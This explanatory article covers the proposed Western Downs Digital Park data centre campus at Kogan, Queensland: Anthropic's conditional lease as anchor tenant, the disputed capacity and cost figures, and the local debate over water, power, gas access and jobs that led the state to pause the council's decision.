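# Anthropic's Role in the Proposed Western Downs Data Centre in Queensland

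## The Western Downs Digital Park and the companies behind it

The Western Downs Digital Park is a data centre campus that Zerra DC, a Singapore-based developer, wants to build on a cattle property at Kogan, Queensland, about 250 km west of Brisbane. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a lease for the first stage. It was the company's first data centre lease in Australia. The campus still has no planning approval. On 27 November 2026, the state government ordered the local council to hold off on its decision for 60 business days, which delays it into 2027.

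Much of the contract is private. The campus is easier to describe because the developer had to file a detailed public application. However, press reports based on that application give three different sizes and two very different prices for the campus.

### What Zerra wants to build

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and their electrical and cooling equipment. The industry usually measures a centre's size in watts rather than floor area, because the power supply limits how many chips can run at once. An ordinary commercial centre may need ten megawatts or less (a megawatt is a million watts). Training and running large AI models takes many chips that each use a lot of power, and developers now propose campuses of a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) or more. At that scale, developers give a strong electricity connection priority over being close to a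 city.

w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026) is the fullest account of the application. The Kogan site covers 725.5 hectares on the Dalby-Kogan Road, about 37 km northwest of Dalby. Braemar, a large transmission substation, is about 600 metres to the south, and a 275-kilovolt line crosses the western part of the property. Several gas-fired power stations operate nearby. The nearest piped water is about 15 km away.

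News reports tend to call the land farmland, but it is also part of the Kogan East Special Industry Area, which planners set aside for heavy industry that has to be kept away from homes. The Wambo Cattle Company owns the property and runs a feedlot there with room for 24,000 head, according to Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus*. *Anthropic taps a deep well of distrust* (Whiteman, 2026) reports that 16,000 cattle were waiting to be fed when Whiteman visited with the local mayor in October.

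Zerra proposes four data centre buildings of 360 MW each, one per stage, with a total floor space of about 195,000 square metres. *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes stage one as a 36,000-square-metre building, a battery-backed power system and a substation. The campus would have its own switching stations to take electricity from the high-voltage lines, and underground cables would carry it to the buildings.

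AAP's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026) adds backup generators to the list. In a typical data centre, batteries steady the supply and cover the first moments of a power cut, and generators take over if the cut lasts. Howland's *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval* (2026) reports that Zerra has not ruled out a gas plant for everyday use rather than backup.

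The plans also include a concrete batching plant and a temporary 1,500-unit village for construction workers. The project team expects construction to take four to six years, so statements that the campus will open in 2027 can refer only to its first part.

### Who does what

Zerra DC leads the development and lodged the application through a project company, WDDP Pty Ltd. The data centre news site Baxtel reports that the investment firm AGP owns Zerra, which used to trade as AGP DC and has projects in India, Japan and Australia. Zerra's other Australian site is a former Ford car plant in Melbourne, and it has applied to build six data centre buildings there. AGP, founded in 2018, claims to have secured 920 MW of capacity in total, less than two-thirds of the capacity planned for the Queensland campus.

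Zerra has two Australian partners. Macquarie Capital, an arm of the financial group Macquarie, backs the project, according to *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Reuters' reporting and does not give the size of Macquarie Capital's stake. The other partner is Australian Data Centres, which is controlled by Dexus, a listed property and infrastructure fund manager. Unnamed people quoted in New Project Media's *AUSTRALIA* say Dexus holds a majority, and corporate filings show that a Dexus company became the ultimate owner in February 2025. Australian Data Centres operates two sites in Canberra, neither larger than 10 MW, while a single building at Kogan would be at least 36 times the size of either.

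Anthropic is an anchor tenant, a property development term for the first large customer, whose promise to lease space helps the developer raise money for the rest. *Built to scale*, by the law firm Allens, notes that investors treat data centres as something like infrastructure because customers sign for 10 to 15 years or longer. The partners have so little comparable capacity in operation that lenders will presumably examine Anthropic closely.

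AAP calls the campus a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic. That looks like a mistake, because according to the other accounts, Zerra is developing the campus with its two partners and Anthropic is renting space there. Zerra and Anthropic issue joint statements, which may have caused the confusion.

The campus is close in size to one Anthropic had reportedly been seeking. In July the *Australian Financial Review* obtained confidential tender documents, which w.media summarised in *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* (2026). In the documents, Anthropic sought a partner to deliver a campus of more than 1.4 GW, with at least 1 GW running by the end of 2027. Anthropic declined to comment on that report.

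### 1.44, 2.16 or 3.24 gigawatts

Published power figures for the campus differ by more than a factor of two. Some cover four buildings and others six. Some include only the computing load, which is the power the computers draw, while others give site demand, which adds cooling and electrical losses.

The application's main planning, economic and transport documents describe a campus of four buildings with a computing load of 1.44 GW. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026), a post on an investment blog, reports that the developer used the same figure when it referred the project to the federal environment regulator. But the electrical design in the application's infrastructure report, by the engineering firm HDR, allows for six buildings, with 2.16 GW of computing load and 3.24 GVA of "total facility demand". w.media asked Urbis, a consultancy working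 on the application, whether the larger design was a future expansion or an inconsistency, but had no answer when it published. Real Estate Source treats the two extra buildings as a possible later addition.

HDR's figure for site demand is one and a half times its figure for computing load. The substation planned for stage one has the same ratio, with 540 MVA for a 360 MW building. At that ratio, four buildings would have a site demand of about 2.16 GVA, so the number 2.16 appears twice with different meanings.

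| | Computing load | Site demand (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Four buildings, as in the application | 1.44 GW | about 2.16 GVA (inferred) |
| Six buildings, as in HDR's electrical design | 2.16 GW | 3.24 GVA |

This coincidence probably explains much of the confusion. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, describes a "2.16GW facility" without saying which meaning applies. EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) reports 1.44 GW of computing, with electricity demand that could reach 2.16 GW, which agrees with the top row of the table. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) also agrees, giving 2.16 GW as the peak capacity of four 360 MW halls. Its estimate of up to 47 GWh a day averages just under 2 GW, about what four buildings would draw if they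 ran close to full capacity.

Howland's "maximum power demand of 3.24GW" matches the six-building design, which is 50% larger than the campus described in the main application. It also replaces volt-amperes with watts. Engineers size cables and transformers in volt-amperes, and the power a site consumes in watts is equal to or somewhat below that figure, so the site demand figures are best read as upper limits.

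### A$14.5 billion or A$32 billion

The economic assessment filed with the application puts the construction cost at A$14.5 billion before goods and services tax, or about A$16 billion with it. Most news reports instead use A$32 billion, rounded from the A$31.9 billion that Real Estate Source gives as the project's reported value when fully built.

The reason for the gap is unclear. Two more buildings at the same cost per megawatt would raise the A$14.5 billion figure only to about A$22 billion. Allens puts the going rate for AI data centres at A$1.5 billion to A$2 billion per 100 MW, or about A$22 billion to A$29 billion for 1.44 GW. By that measure, the application's figure looks low and the headline figure looks high. One guess is that the lower figure leaves out some equipment and the higher one includes more than construction. Anthropic's tender, as reported in July, assumed US$12 billion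 to US$15 billion of debt and equity for a campus of about this size. At the exchange rate Oladimeji used in August, that is roughly A$17 billion to A$21 billion, closer to the construction cost than to the headline figure. Of the two published figures, only the A$14.5 billion has a stated basis, and it is the safer one for comparisons with other building projects.

AAP's report of the freeze gives the cost as "$32 million" in both the text and a photo caption, a misprint for $32 billion. At Allens' rate, A$32 million would pay for about two megawatts.

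### Is it Australia's largest?

The claim comes from the project's proponents (Craze, 2026, *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West*), and it holds up against other known proposals. The closest in size is a campus at Cooke Plains in South Australia, which its developer has just enlarged to 1.2 GW, according to w.media's *Skylab upsizes South Australia data centre to 1.2GW*. Allens mentions a 720 MW plan in Victoria. The NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere’s biggest data centre gets the green light* announces the approval of a A$3.1 billion centre in Sydney, but construction at Kogan would cost more than four times as much.

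Australia has about 1.6 GW of operating capacity across 163 data centres, according to the Reuters figures that Constantin cites, so the average centre is just under 10 MW. The four buildings at Kogan would equal 90 per cent of that national total. Allens gives a lower total of 1.3 GW for 2025, which the campus would exceed. Belinda Dennett, who heads the lobby group Data Centres Australia, made a similar comparison when she spoke to Capital Brief about Anthropic's reported search for 1.4 GW, and cautioned that the investment might not go ahead. AirTrunk's SYD3 campus in western Sydney, billed in 2021 as the largest in the Asia-Pacific outside China, has a little over 320 MW, roughly as much as one Kogan building would have.

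These comparisons are between a planned campus and facilities already operating. Constantin cites forecasts that the operating total will reach 3.9 GW by 2030, before the campus could be complete on the developer's schedule.

Anthropic's lease may not be Australia's largest, despite the size of the campus. Allens reports that CDC Data Centres, an Australian operator, recently won a 555 MW contract, the biggest in the country's history and more than double the previous record of 250 MW, set only in April. The whole Kogan campus would be about two and a half times as large as that contract, but Anthropic has leased only the first stage. If that stage is one 360 MW building, Anthropic's lease is well short of CDC's.

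### Timeline to the freeze

All the dates are in 2026.

- 16 August: Western Downs Regional Council, which assesses the project under state planning law, receives the application.
- 16 September: Dexus discloses the project to investors in a release titled Dexus' *Australian Data Centres* (2026). The Queensland premier, David Crisafulli, announces that Anthropic will move in, as reported in Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says*. EconoTimes has Anthropic's name coming out on 15 September, perhaps because of the time difference with the United States.
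- 28 September: the federal environmental referral begins. Under the EPBC Act, Australia's national environment law, the regulator first decides whether a project is a "controlled action", meaning one that needs a full federal assessment.
- 11 November: the council's period for public submissions closes.
- 25 November: the National Environmental Protection Agency decides, 58 days after the referral began, that the campus is not a controlled action. Sean gives the date and the project number, EPBC 2026/10667. The decision removes the need for further federal environmental assessment and leaves the council's decision still to come.
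- 27 November: Jarrod Bleijie, Queensland's deputy premier, issues the direction to the council through the Government Gazette. AAP describes it as a "two-month stay", but the 60 days are business days, so the freeze lasts at least twelve weeks.

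## What Anthropic has agreed to lease and what remains undisclosed

On 16 September 2026, Premier David Crisafulli told Queensland's parliament that Anthropic had signed "an historic agreement for their first Australian data centre" earlier that day, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. His statement is the best on-the-record evidence that the deal exists, but it does not include the deal's size, price or length. The title of Dexus's release that day does not mention Anthropic. Reuters could not reach Anthropic at the time, and two months later the company declined to comment for Reuters' *Anthropic’s Australian data centre overwhelmingly opposed by residents* (2026).

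Most of the other published terms come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in September, so they count as reported rather than documented.

### The reported terms

According to *边喊“AI放缓”边扩张算力？*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, two of those people said that Anthropic signed the lease with Zerra DC and that the campus should start operating in phases from 2027. They also said the deal still needs approval from Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB).

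Anthropic reportedly wants the site for inference, running finished models to answer users' requests, rather than for training new ones, though Kanchwala attributes this to a single source. It is plausible because Anthropic already has large Australian customers. w.media's *Anthropic opens Sydney office as it explores AI infrastructure expansion* lists Canva, Quantium and Commonwealth Bank. Copyright law also makes training in Australia less attractive. AAP's *Caution on copyright changes as Claude comes to town* (2026) reports an OpenAI executive's warning that OpenAI could not invest in Australian training centres under the current rules. Anthropic has also lobbied for changes. However, AI data centres can often do both jobs, and it is not known whether the lease restricts Anthropic to inference.

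How much of the campus Anthropic has leased is less clear. Kanchwala writes that the lease "covers a data centre campus" of 2.16 GW, which suggests that Anthropic has taken the whole site. According to the report in Dunya News, Anthropic "will lease a data centre" in a park whose plans show four buildings, which suggests a smaller lease. The smaller lease fits the usual description of the deal as covering the first stage, but neither the premier nor Reuters' sources are quoted giving the leased capacity in megawatts.

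"First stage" probably means one 360 MW building. But Oladimeji's labels for the later buildings begin with 1B and 2A, so "stage one" could also mean a pair of buildings totalling 720 MW.

On that assumption, Anthropic has leased a quarter of the planned computing load. A quarter of the construction cost in the application is about A$3.6 billion, and a quarter of the A$32 billion headline figure is A$8 billion. The first building may cost more than an equal share, since it needs roads and electrical works that later buildings can use. The developer and its lenders would pay the construction costs up front, and Anthropic would pay rent over many years. In most leases of this kind, the tenant also buys its own computers, which can cost more than the building.

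AAP reported in September that Zerra has "forked out about $30 billion" to build the centre. That figure can only be the planned value of the campus, because Zerra does not yet have permission to build it.

### Tenant or partner?

AAP's September story describes a "long-term lease", and Reuters calls Anthropic the "anchor tenant". AAP's report on the freeze calls the campus a joint venture, which would make Anthropic a part-owner that shares in the profits and losses, but no account of the signing gives Anthropic a share in the campus.

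MacroBusiness and Sean both call the project "Anthropic-backed", which is easy to misread because the only backing on record is Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

Tender documents leaked in July indicated that Anthropic was prepared to help develop the campus as well as lease capacity there, according to w.media. A side agreement to invest in the campus is therefore possible, but there is no published evidence of one. If the project failed, an investor would lose its share of the money already spent on design and land, while a tenant whose lease never took effect would mainly lose time and legal fees.

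### How a conditional lease works

A conditional lease, which Australian property lawyers usually call an agreement for lease, is a signed agreement that takes effect only when stated conditions are met. The details of Anthropic's agreement are private.

1. The developer and the tenant sign the agreement, with the full lease attached. It sets the rent, the building's specification and the conditions. From that day neither side can simply change its mind.
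2. Each side works on the conditions in its control. The developer applies for planning approval and a grid connection, and a foreign tenant applies for investment clearance. The agreement generally requires reasonable efforts and states who may waive each condition.
3. The agreement sets a long-stop date, which is the deadline for meeting the conditions. If it passes, one or both sides can usually walk away without paying compensation. They can also agree to extend it, and often do if both still want the building.
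4. Once the last condition is met, the lease becomes binding in full and construction can start. A second set of deadlines then applies to the building work, often with rent reductions or other penalties if the developer finishes late.
5. The developer tests the power and cooling systems at full load and hands the building over, often one hall at a time. The tenant installs its computers.
6. The tenant starts paying rent, either at handover or after an agreed rent-free period.

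If the Kogan lease follows this pattern, Anthropic will pay no rent until there is a working building.

FIRB approval is the only condition named in press reports. Australian law treats a long lease as an interest in land, so a foreign tenant can need clearance much as a foreign buyer would. The board advises the federal treasurer, who decides. The condition is reported only as approval of the transaction, which leaves open whether the applicant is Anthropic, Zerra (itself a foreign company) or both. Governments do not routinely announce these clearances, so this condition could be met without public notice.

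Parties often sign first and seek FIRB approval afterwards. Dexus (2026) announced in July that it had exchanged contracts to sell 480 Queen Street, a Brisbane office building, for A$700 million. That sale was also subject to FIRB approval.

Planning approval is almost certainly a condition too, although no published account lists it. Without it, Zerra would be promising a building that the council could forbid, and few developers would accept that risk. A grid connection is probably another condition, since the building would be useless without it.

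### Why lenders want a tenant first

A data centre earns nothing while it is under construction, and an empty one is hard to use for anything else. Suppose the first building costs A$3.6 billion and Zerra borrows A$2.5 billion of that at 7 per cent (loan terms invented for illustration). Zerra would owe A$175 million a year in interest before repaying any of the debt. A lender that funded the building without a tenant would be taking the risk that none could be found. With a signed lease, the lender can compare the promised rent with the loan payments and judge whether the tenant can pay.

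Zerra needs a tenant to raise the money, but Anthropic has no reason to commit to a building that may never exist. A conditional lease solves this problem because Anthropic commits on the condition that the project can go ahead, and Zerra can show that commitment to banks and investors. Banks would still normally hold back most of their money until the conditions are met.

Leasing before completion is now the norm for data centres. *Private capital leading the surge into data centres*, by the Australian law firm Mallesons, forecast that more than 90 per cent of new space would be leased in advance by 2025. Anthropic also uses this model elsewhere. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced a venture that will develop sites, initially in the United States, with Anthropic as anchor tenant.

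An anchor tenant seems especially useful at Kogan because New Project Media reports that one of Zerra's partners, Australian Data Centres, has sounded out the market for outside investors in its projects. Such investors would find a campus with a well-known first customer much easier to assess. The lease does less for the other three buildings, which still have no announced tenant, though it may help attract one.

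Lenders also care which company signed. Large foreign firms often rent through a local subsidiary, which may own very little. If Anthropic did so here, a lender would probably ask for a guarantee from the American parent or for a backstop, which is a third party's promise to pay the rent if the tenant does not. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November at a value of roughly US$1.5 trillion. That is reassuring, but a share price reflects hopes of future profit, and a lender wants to know whether the company can pay rent every month for a decade or more.

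### The promises on power

Reuters' sources said Zerra will arrange power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity from renewable generators. The sources said Zerra will also pay to connect the campus to the grid and will not pass those connection costs on to existing users.

Both 李 and Kanchwala attribute these commitments to Zerra. Anthropic may end up paying for them through its rent, but neither says that it promised to. They also don't say how much renewable power Zerra will buy, from what date, or whether it will come from new or existing wind and solar farms. A promise to pay for the connection might not cover upgrades elsewhere in the network or any rise in electricity prices caused by the extra demand.

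Anthropic's own written commitment is broader and weaker. In April 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian Government, under which it "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres. The government had released those expectations on 23 March, according to *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, a media release by ministers Ayres and Charlton.

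The Nightly's *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government* summarises the government's expectations for data centres, which give priority to those that use clean energy, hire Australians and do not harm the communities around them. The expectations are not law, although the government said they show how it will treat major proposals. The memorandum is not binding either. Baxtel's *Anthropic Considers Investment in Australian Data Center Infrastructure* quotes the memorandum as "not intended to have legal effect" and notes that it never explicitly mentions investment in data centres.

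Crisafulli told parliament that the deal would add energy to the grid. He may have meant the renewable contracts, but the campus would use a great deal of power, and contracts add supply only if they lead someone to build new generation. Unless the lease contains a stronger commitment, residents would have little basis for holding Anthropic to a promise on power. Conditions in a planning approval would be easier to enforce.

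### What is still private

Developers sometimes publish much more about a lease of this size. CDC's announcement of the record Australian contract mentioned earlier, carried by Scoop as *CDC Signs 555MW Data Centre Contract With US Customer*, gave the main terms but not the customer's name. At Kogan, the customer is known to be Anthropic, but the main terms remain undisclosed.

| | CDC's 555 MW contract | Anthropic's lease at Kogan |
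|---|---|---|
| Customer | An unnamed US company | Anthropic |
| Size | 555 MW | Unpublished; 360 MW if it covers one building |
| Length | 30 years, including up to 20 years of renewal options | "Long-term" |
| Start | Financial years 2028 and 2029 | In phases from 2027 |
| Customer's credit standing | High-end investment grade | Unpublished |

In CDC's example, the customer may be committed to only 10 of the 30 years if the other 20 are optional. Similarly, a report that Anthropic had signed a 30-year lease would not show how long it was committed unless the report included the number of optional years.

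Several other terms of the Kogan lease are private:

- The rent, and whether it rises with inflation or with the cost of construction.
- The long-stop date, and any other right to leave. A tenant may be able to cancel if the building is very late, or if the grid connection provides less power than promised.
- The company that signed for Anthropic, and any guarantee from the parent.
- Any option on the later buildings. An option would let Anthropic take more space on agreed terms without having to commit now. A right of first refusal would be weaker, giving it only the chance to match another tenant's offer.

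Of these, the option may matter most for judging Anthropic's plans. The lease could be the first step towards a campus of more than a gigawatt if Anthropic has an option, but without one the company may have rented a single building and have no special claim on the rest.

### The search before the lease, and the A$21.6 billion plan

Anthropic had been looking for computing capacity in Australia for at least six months before it signed. When it opened its Sydney office around March, it indicated it might rent capacity from other companies' data centres. In April, after signing the federal memorandum, it said it was "exploring investments in data centre infrastructure and energy throughout the country", as quoted in The Standard's *AI giant Anthropic says exploring Australia data centre investments*.

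Anthropic also considered New South Wales. *AI giant Anthropic wanted massive data centre capacity in NSW*, from the United States Studies Centre, describes internal state government emails showing that Anthropic was interested in up to 5 GW in that state alone. That is about three times the capacity of all of Australia's existing data centres.

On 5 July, the *Australian Financial Review* reported on the confidential tender. In response, *Anthropic's $21.6b Aussie grab* (Switzer, 2026) used a headline figure of A$21.6 billion. *Anthropic plans to buy 1.4-GW Australian data centre capacity, AFR reports* (2026) says the project could cost as much as $15 billion. The two figures match if the second is in US dollars and an Australian dollar buys about 69 US cents. So A$21.6 billion was the top of the estimated range for building a whole campus, and Anthropic had not committed to spend it.

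The summaries of the *Review*'s story do not name a site, so it is unclear whether the plan concerned Kogan, though the campus Anthropic wanted was about the size of Zerra's. Zerra lodged its application six weeks after the story appeared. A filing with engineering, transport and economic studies takes months to prepare, so Zerra had probably chosen the land before the tender became public. It may have designed the campus with Anthropic's requirements in mind, or it may already have had a project of about the right size.

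The timetable fits less well. To have the tender's 1 GW running at Kogan by the end of 2027, Zerra would need to finish three of the four buildings within about 15 months of the signing, but it has scheduled four to six years for the whole campus. Even if one 360 MW building opened on time, it would supply just over a third of what Anthropic wanted by that date.

The most likely explanation is that the tender led to the lease but Anthropic signed for much less than it originally sought. No public document confirms a link between the tender and the lease, so the A$21.6 billion can't be treated as the value of the Kogan deal.

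## The arguments for building the campus and for delaying or refusing it

When Queensland froze the council's decision in November, both supporters and opponents of the campus welcomed the freeze. AAP quotes approving statements from Zerra, Anthropic, Western Downs mayor Andrew Smith, and the community group Western Downs Says Pause. They could agree partly because many of the objections are conditional. Some people want the campus stopped, while others want answers or guarantees before the council approves it.

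### Why Kogan

In their joint statement, Zerra and Anthropic called the Western Downs one of the best places in Australia to build AI infrastructure. Sending data long distances through fibre-optic cable is much cheaper than supplying the same centre's power through new transmission lines, so it can make sense to put the computers near the power stations. w.media describes the aim as moving AI computing out of Sydney and Melbourne to where the power is generated. Zerra says the region has about 5.4 GW of generation and storage, according to Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026).

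Zerra also told Craze that the region is well placed to attract more renewable generation and battery storage. A large customer that runs day and night could help wind and solar developers finance new projects, so supporters can argue that the campus would add to electricity supply as well as demand.

The site avoids some of the problems of building in a city. Reuters reports that Goodman Group, a property company, scrapped a A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney in September after a public backlash, and that the operator NextDC delayed one in Melbourne when residents objected to its energy use. The Kogan site is near power stations, on land that planners have already set aside for heavy industry. If Australia is going to have gigawatt campuses, this is a reasonable kind of place for one.

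Western Downs Regional Council has been making a similar case for years. It has trademarked the phrase "The Energy Capital of Queensland", and its *Communities Partnering Framework* credits major projects with bringing investment, jobs, better infrastructure and work for local businesses. The framework also acknowledges that large construction projects have cumulative impacts. Several projects at once can compete for the same tradespeople, rental houses and roads.

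Smith was enthusiastic in September but stressed that the project still needed approval. According to AAP's *Boom or bust?* (2026), Premier David Crisafulli presented the deal as a major coup after meeting Anthropic in the United States.

Anthropic's public reasons are mostly about Australia as a whole. In March it told The Nightly that more computing capacity in Australia was "a natural fit" with its belief that democracies should lead in AI development (*AI giant Anthropic to set up Sydney office*). That argument would also apply to a data centre elsewhere in the country.

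### Jobs, spending and housing

The joint statement promises local people "skilled, long-term careers for the next generation close to home". It gives no job numbers, but news outlets have reported three sets of figures.

| Source | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Economic assessment in the application, reported by Real Estate Source | about 1,500, direct | about 1,400, on site |
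| Andrew Smith, quoted by AAP | more than 2,000 | 1,000 or more |
| AAP's own summary | not given | up to 1,000 |

The figures probably all come from the developer. Smith introduced the figure for permanent jobs with "we're being told". AAP seems to have reported the mayor's minimum of 1,000 as a maximum.

Real Estate Source reports that the application promises 1,400 permanent jobs at the completed campus, or 350 for each of the four buildings if divided equally. If Anthropic has leased one building, roughly three-quarters of those jobs depend on buildings that have no announced tenant. The total also does not subtract any jobs that would be lost at the cattle feedlot the campus would replace.

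Even 350 jobs is a lot for one data centre. Machines do most of the work in a finished centre, and the permanent staff are mainly technicians, engineers and security guards. The figure is possible, because these buildings would be unusually large and the forecast may include contractors and the tenants' own employees. But the forecast should be broken down by occupation, which would also show how many of the jobs are the skilled careers mentioned in the joint statement.

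Supporters can compare the campus's job forecast with employment at the Western Downs Green Power Hub, a 400 MW solar farm near Chinchilla that provides up to 14 ongoing jobs, according to the Queensland Government's *Renewable energy in Darling Downs South West*. Even if the forecast were four times too high, a single building would still employ about six times as many people as the solar farm.

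The economic assessment also estimates that the finished campus would add about A$760 million a year in direct and indirect gross value added to Queensland's economy. Gross value added is the value of what a business produces minus the goods and services it buys in. It includes wages and profits, some of which could go to owners and lenders far from Queensland. The estimate also covers the whole state, so a forecast of wages and purchases in the Western Downs would be more useful to a shop owner in Dalby.

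Zerra plans to house up to 1,500 workers in the temporary village, the same number as the construction workforce in the application. If Smith's figure of more than 2,000 is right and they are all on site at once, at least 500 would need somewhere else to live, unless they were already local. Workers who eat and sleep on site also spend less in the towns' shops and pubs.

The 1,400 permanent employees would need ordinary homes, because the village is temporary. Rents in Western Downs towns such as Chinchilla and Miles rose steeply in the early 2010s while gas companies were building their export projects, which hurt tenants, then fell when construction ended, which hurt people who had bought at the peak. More permanent jobs would make the campus less like the gas boom but put more lasting pressure on housing.

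### What the farmers are worried about

Liza Balmain, a farmer and spokesperson for Save our Darling Downs, told AAP in September that there were "many unanswered questions", including where the campus would get its water and power.

The region had five good seasons after the 2019 drought, and Balmain thinks people became complacent about water just as an El Niño, a Pacific climate pattern that often brings dry weather to eastern Australia, was taking hold. If the proposal had arrived during the drought, she said, "there would be more willingness to put the brakes on". She also said a bigger population would need water too. Zerra's plan to cool the buildings with air instead of evaporating water addresses only part of her concern, because it would not reduce what new residents use.

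Objectors worry about the campus's effect on power supply and prices. *"Bowen test:" Giant data centre plan will challenge federal resolve on renewables* (Hannam, 2026) reports analysts' warning that the campus could take up to a fifth of the state's grid unless governments make it bring its own renewable supply. MacroBusiness puts the share at about a quarter.

The Climate Council, an Australian advocacy group, says the campus would use three times as much power as Brisbane's 1.4 million residents and cause an extra 6.6 million tonnes of climate pollution a year. The emissions estimate depends heavily on which power stations supply the electricity, and it would be much lower if Zerra's renewable contracts paid for enough new wind and solar farms.

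Balmain's broadest complaint was that everything rested on "assurances from the premier and the council". Better figures from Zerra would not fully resolve this complaint, because they would also be assurances unless someone could enforce them.

### Is there a gap in the law?

Angela Prenzler, speaking for Western Downs Says Pause, made the same complaint about the law. She said there was "no current specific legislation at any level of government" to prevent or reduce the impacts of the campus, which she described as one of the biggest industrial projects in Australia's history.

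General planning and environmental laws do apply to the campus. The important word in Prenzler's statement is "specific", and a comparison with renewable energy supports her. According to Western Downs Regional Council's *Major Developments in the Western Downs*, developers of wind farms, solar farms of 1 MW or more and batteries of 50 MW or more must submit two extra documents before the council can accept their applications:

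- A social impact assessment, which examines effects on things like housing, local services and the workforce.
- A signed community benefit agreement, which sets out what the developer will provide for the community.

These rules are aimed at renewable energy, and nothing in the reporting on Kogan suggests that they cover a data centre. A farmer who wanted to host a one-megawatt solar farm would therefore face a requirement that may not apply to a campus using more than a thousand times as much power. It is unclear whether the large batteries in Zerra's plans would bring any part of the project under the rules.

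The nearest thing to a national rule for data centres is the federal expectations that Anthropic accepted in April. Microsoft has also agreed to them, according to Information Age's *Concern over Australia's most power hungry data centre*. Objectors have a recent reason to distrust voluntary standards like these. The Point's *Six weeks after Albanese pledged renewable powered data centres* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made an exception to his own policy in August, allowing the Northern Territory to go ahead with a proposed A$40 billion gas-powered data centre.

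The same article cites the market operator's count of 225 data centres that may be in the pipeline nationally, including Kogan. A council that assesses one application at a time would struggle to judge the combined effect of that many projects on the grid. This is probably the best argument for waiting for a new law, but writing one could take years, and Zerra could reasonably object to rules introduced after it had filed its application.

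### What Shell's gas business wants

QGC, Shell's Queensland gas business, asked the council not to approve the campus until Zerra guarantees that it will not affect gas operations, according to a Voltgrid News summary of a report in Capital Brief. QGC also said it was "willing to work constructively" with the developer, the council and government agencies, and Shell said it does not oppose data centres in general.

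QGC produces coal seam gas, which comes from many wells spread across farmland, with pipes to collect the gas and the water that comes up with it. In Queensland, the right to extract gas is separate from ownership of the land above, so a gas company can have wells and pipelines on someone else's cattle property. This works tolerably well when the land is mostly grass, but is harder on a site with four very large buildings, at least two substations and a network of underground cables.

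The published reports do not give the wording of the guarantee. QGC might want continued access to its wells and pipes, safe distances between gas equipment and buildings, or the freedom to drill later. It might also want protection from liability if gas extraction causes the ground to settle under a building.

The gas industry is still expanding nearby. In August Shell (2026) announced that QGC would connect 137 new wells in the Western Downs, in existing permit areas near Wandoan, Chinchilla and Tara. Arrow Energy, a separate company that Shell and PetroChina own equally, plans a gas project worth A$500 million or more at Kogan itself, according to its *Australian Industry Participation Plan Summary* (2026).

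QGC's objection complicates Zerra's argument that Kogan is an established energy area. The location puts the campus close to power lines, but also among companies that already have rights to the land and what lies under it. Zerra also needs good relations with these companies because most of the water it proposes to use in construction is treated water from gas operations.

A contract could settle this objection more easily than the others, because QGC and Zerra are both companies and land access agreements are routine in the gas industry. Farmers worried about the next drought have no comparable way to negotiate.

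### 598 submissions and 24,738 signatures

The best count of the public submissions comes from a filing made on Zerra's behalf, which Reuters reported on 20 November.

| Position | Submissions |
|---|---|
| In support | 2 |
| Neutral | 1 |
| Opposed, or asking for a delay | 595 |
| Total | 598 |

A later count, whose origin is unclear, has 625 opposed out of 627, or 99.7 per cent instead of 99.5. Voltgrid News also mentions 757, but that is the number of documents on the council's website.

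Zerra had no reason to exaggerate the opposition, so its filing is good evidence that almost everyone who wrote in was unhappy with the application as it stood. But the 595 include both people who opposed the campus and people who asked for a delay until Zerra had met certain environmental requirements. Reuters does not say how many were in each group.

The federal environmental decision came two weeks after submissions closed, so it may have satisfied some of the people who wanted a delay, though probably not many. According to Voltgrid News, the material Zerra sent to the federal regulator did not cover power demand, water use or emissions.

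Only about a third of the submissions, or roughly 200, came from people living within 200 km of the site, so the count does not fully support the Reuters headline's description of the campus as "overwhelmingly opposed by residents". Even 200 km is a generous definition of local, since a circle of that radius covers nearly as much land as England and, in this case, includes the city of Toowoomba.

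The submissions don't reliably measure what residents think, because people chose whether to write in. People who expect a project to harm them are much more likely to write to a council than people who mildly like it or haven't thought about it. Estimating residents' views would require polling a random sample of them, and no such poll of the Western Downs has appeared in the coverage.

Organised campaigns can also raise the number of submissions. Williamson (2026), in *EPBC fields tsunami of submissions on renewables-backed data centre*, reports that another Australian project received 481 submissions after a campaign against its plans for gas. At Kogan, Capital Brief noted that QGC's objection was not an activist group's template, which suggests that some of the others were. Nobody has published the number of form letters. A person who signs a form letter may care as much as someone who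 writes their own, but 100 copies of one letter give the council only one set of arguments.

The council received five objections in the month before Anthropic's name came out on 15 September, and the other 590 or so submissions in the eight weeks after that. Most of the increase seems more likely to have come from people hearing of the campus for the first time, when the premier's announcement made it national news, than from opposition to Anthropic or to AI. The objectors mainly wrote about water, electricity, noise, housing and damage to roads, and those complaints would apply to any tenant.

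The petition is much larger. AAP reports almost 25,000 signatures since August, and Voltgrid News counts 24,738 on a state e-petition. Only about 35,000 people live in the Western Downs, including children, so a large share of the signatures must have come from elsewhere. They show that opposition reaches well beyond Kogan, but are weak evidence of how strong it is there.

Local groups can draw on a tradition of protest. The fight against coal seam gas in this part of Queensland helped create Lock the Gate, now a national alliance of farmers and environmentalists. AAP's reports on the campus quote the two local groups but not Lock the Gate.

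The council must consider the submissions when it decides, but it does not have to follow the majority. One well-documented objection about a water source could matter more than hundreds of short ones. For the same reason, the fact that only two letters supported the project does not show that it lacks merit.

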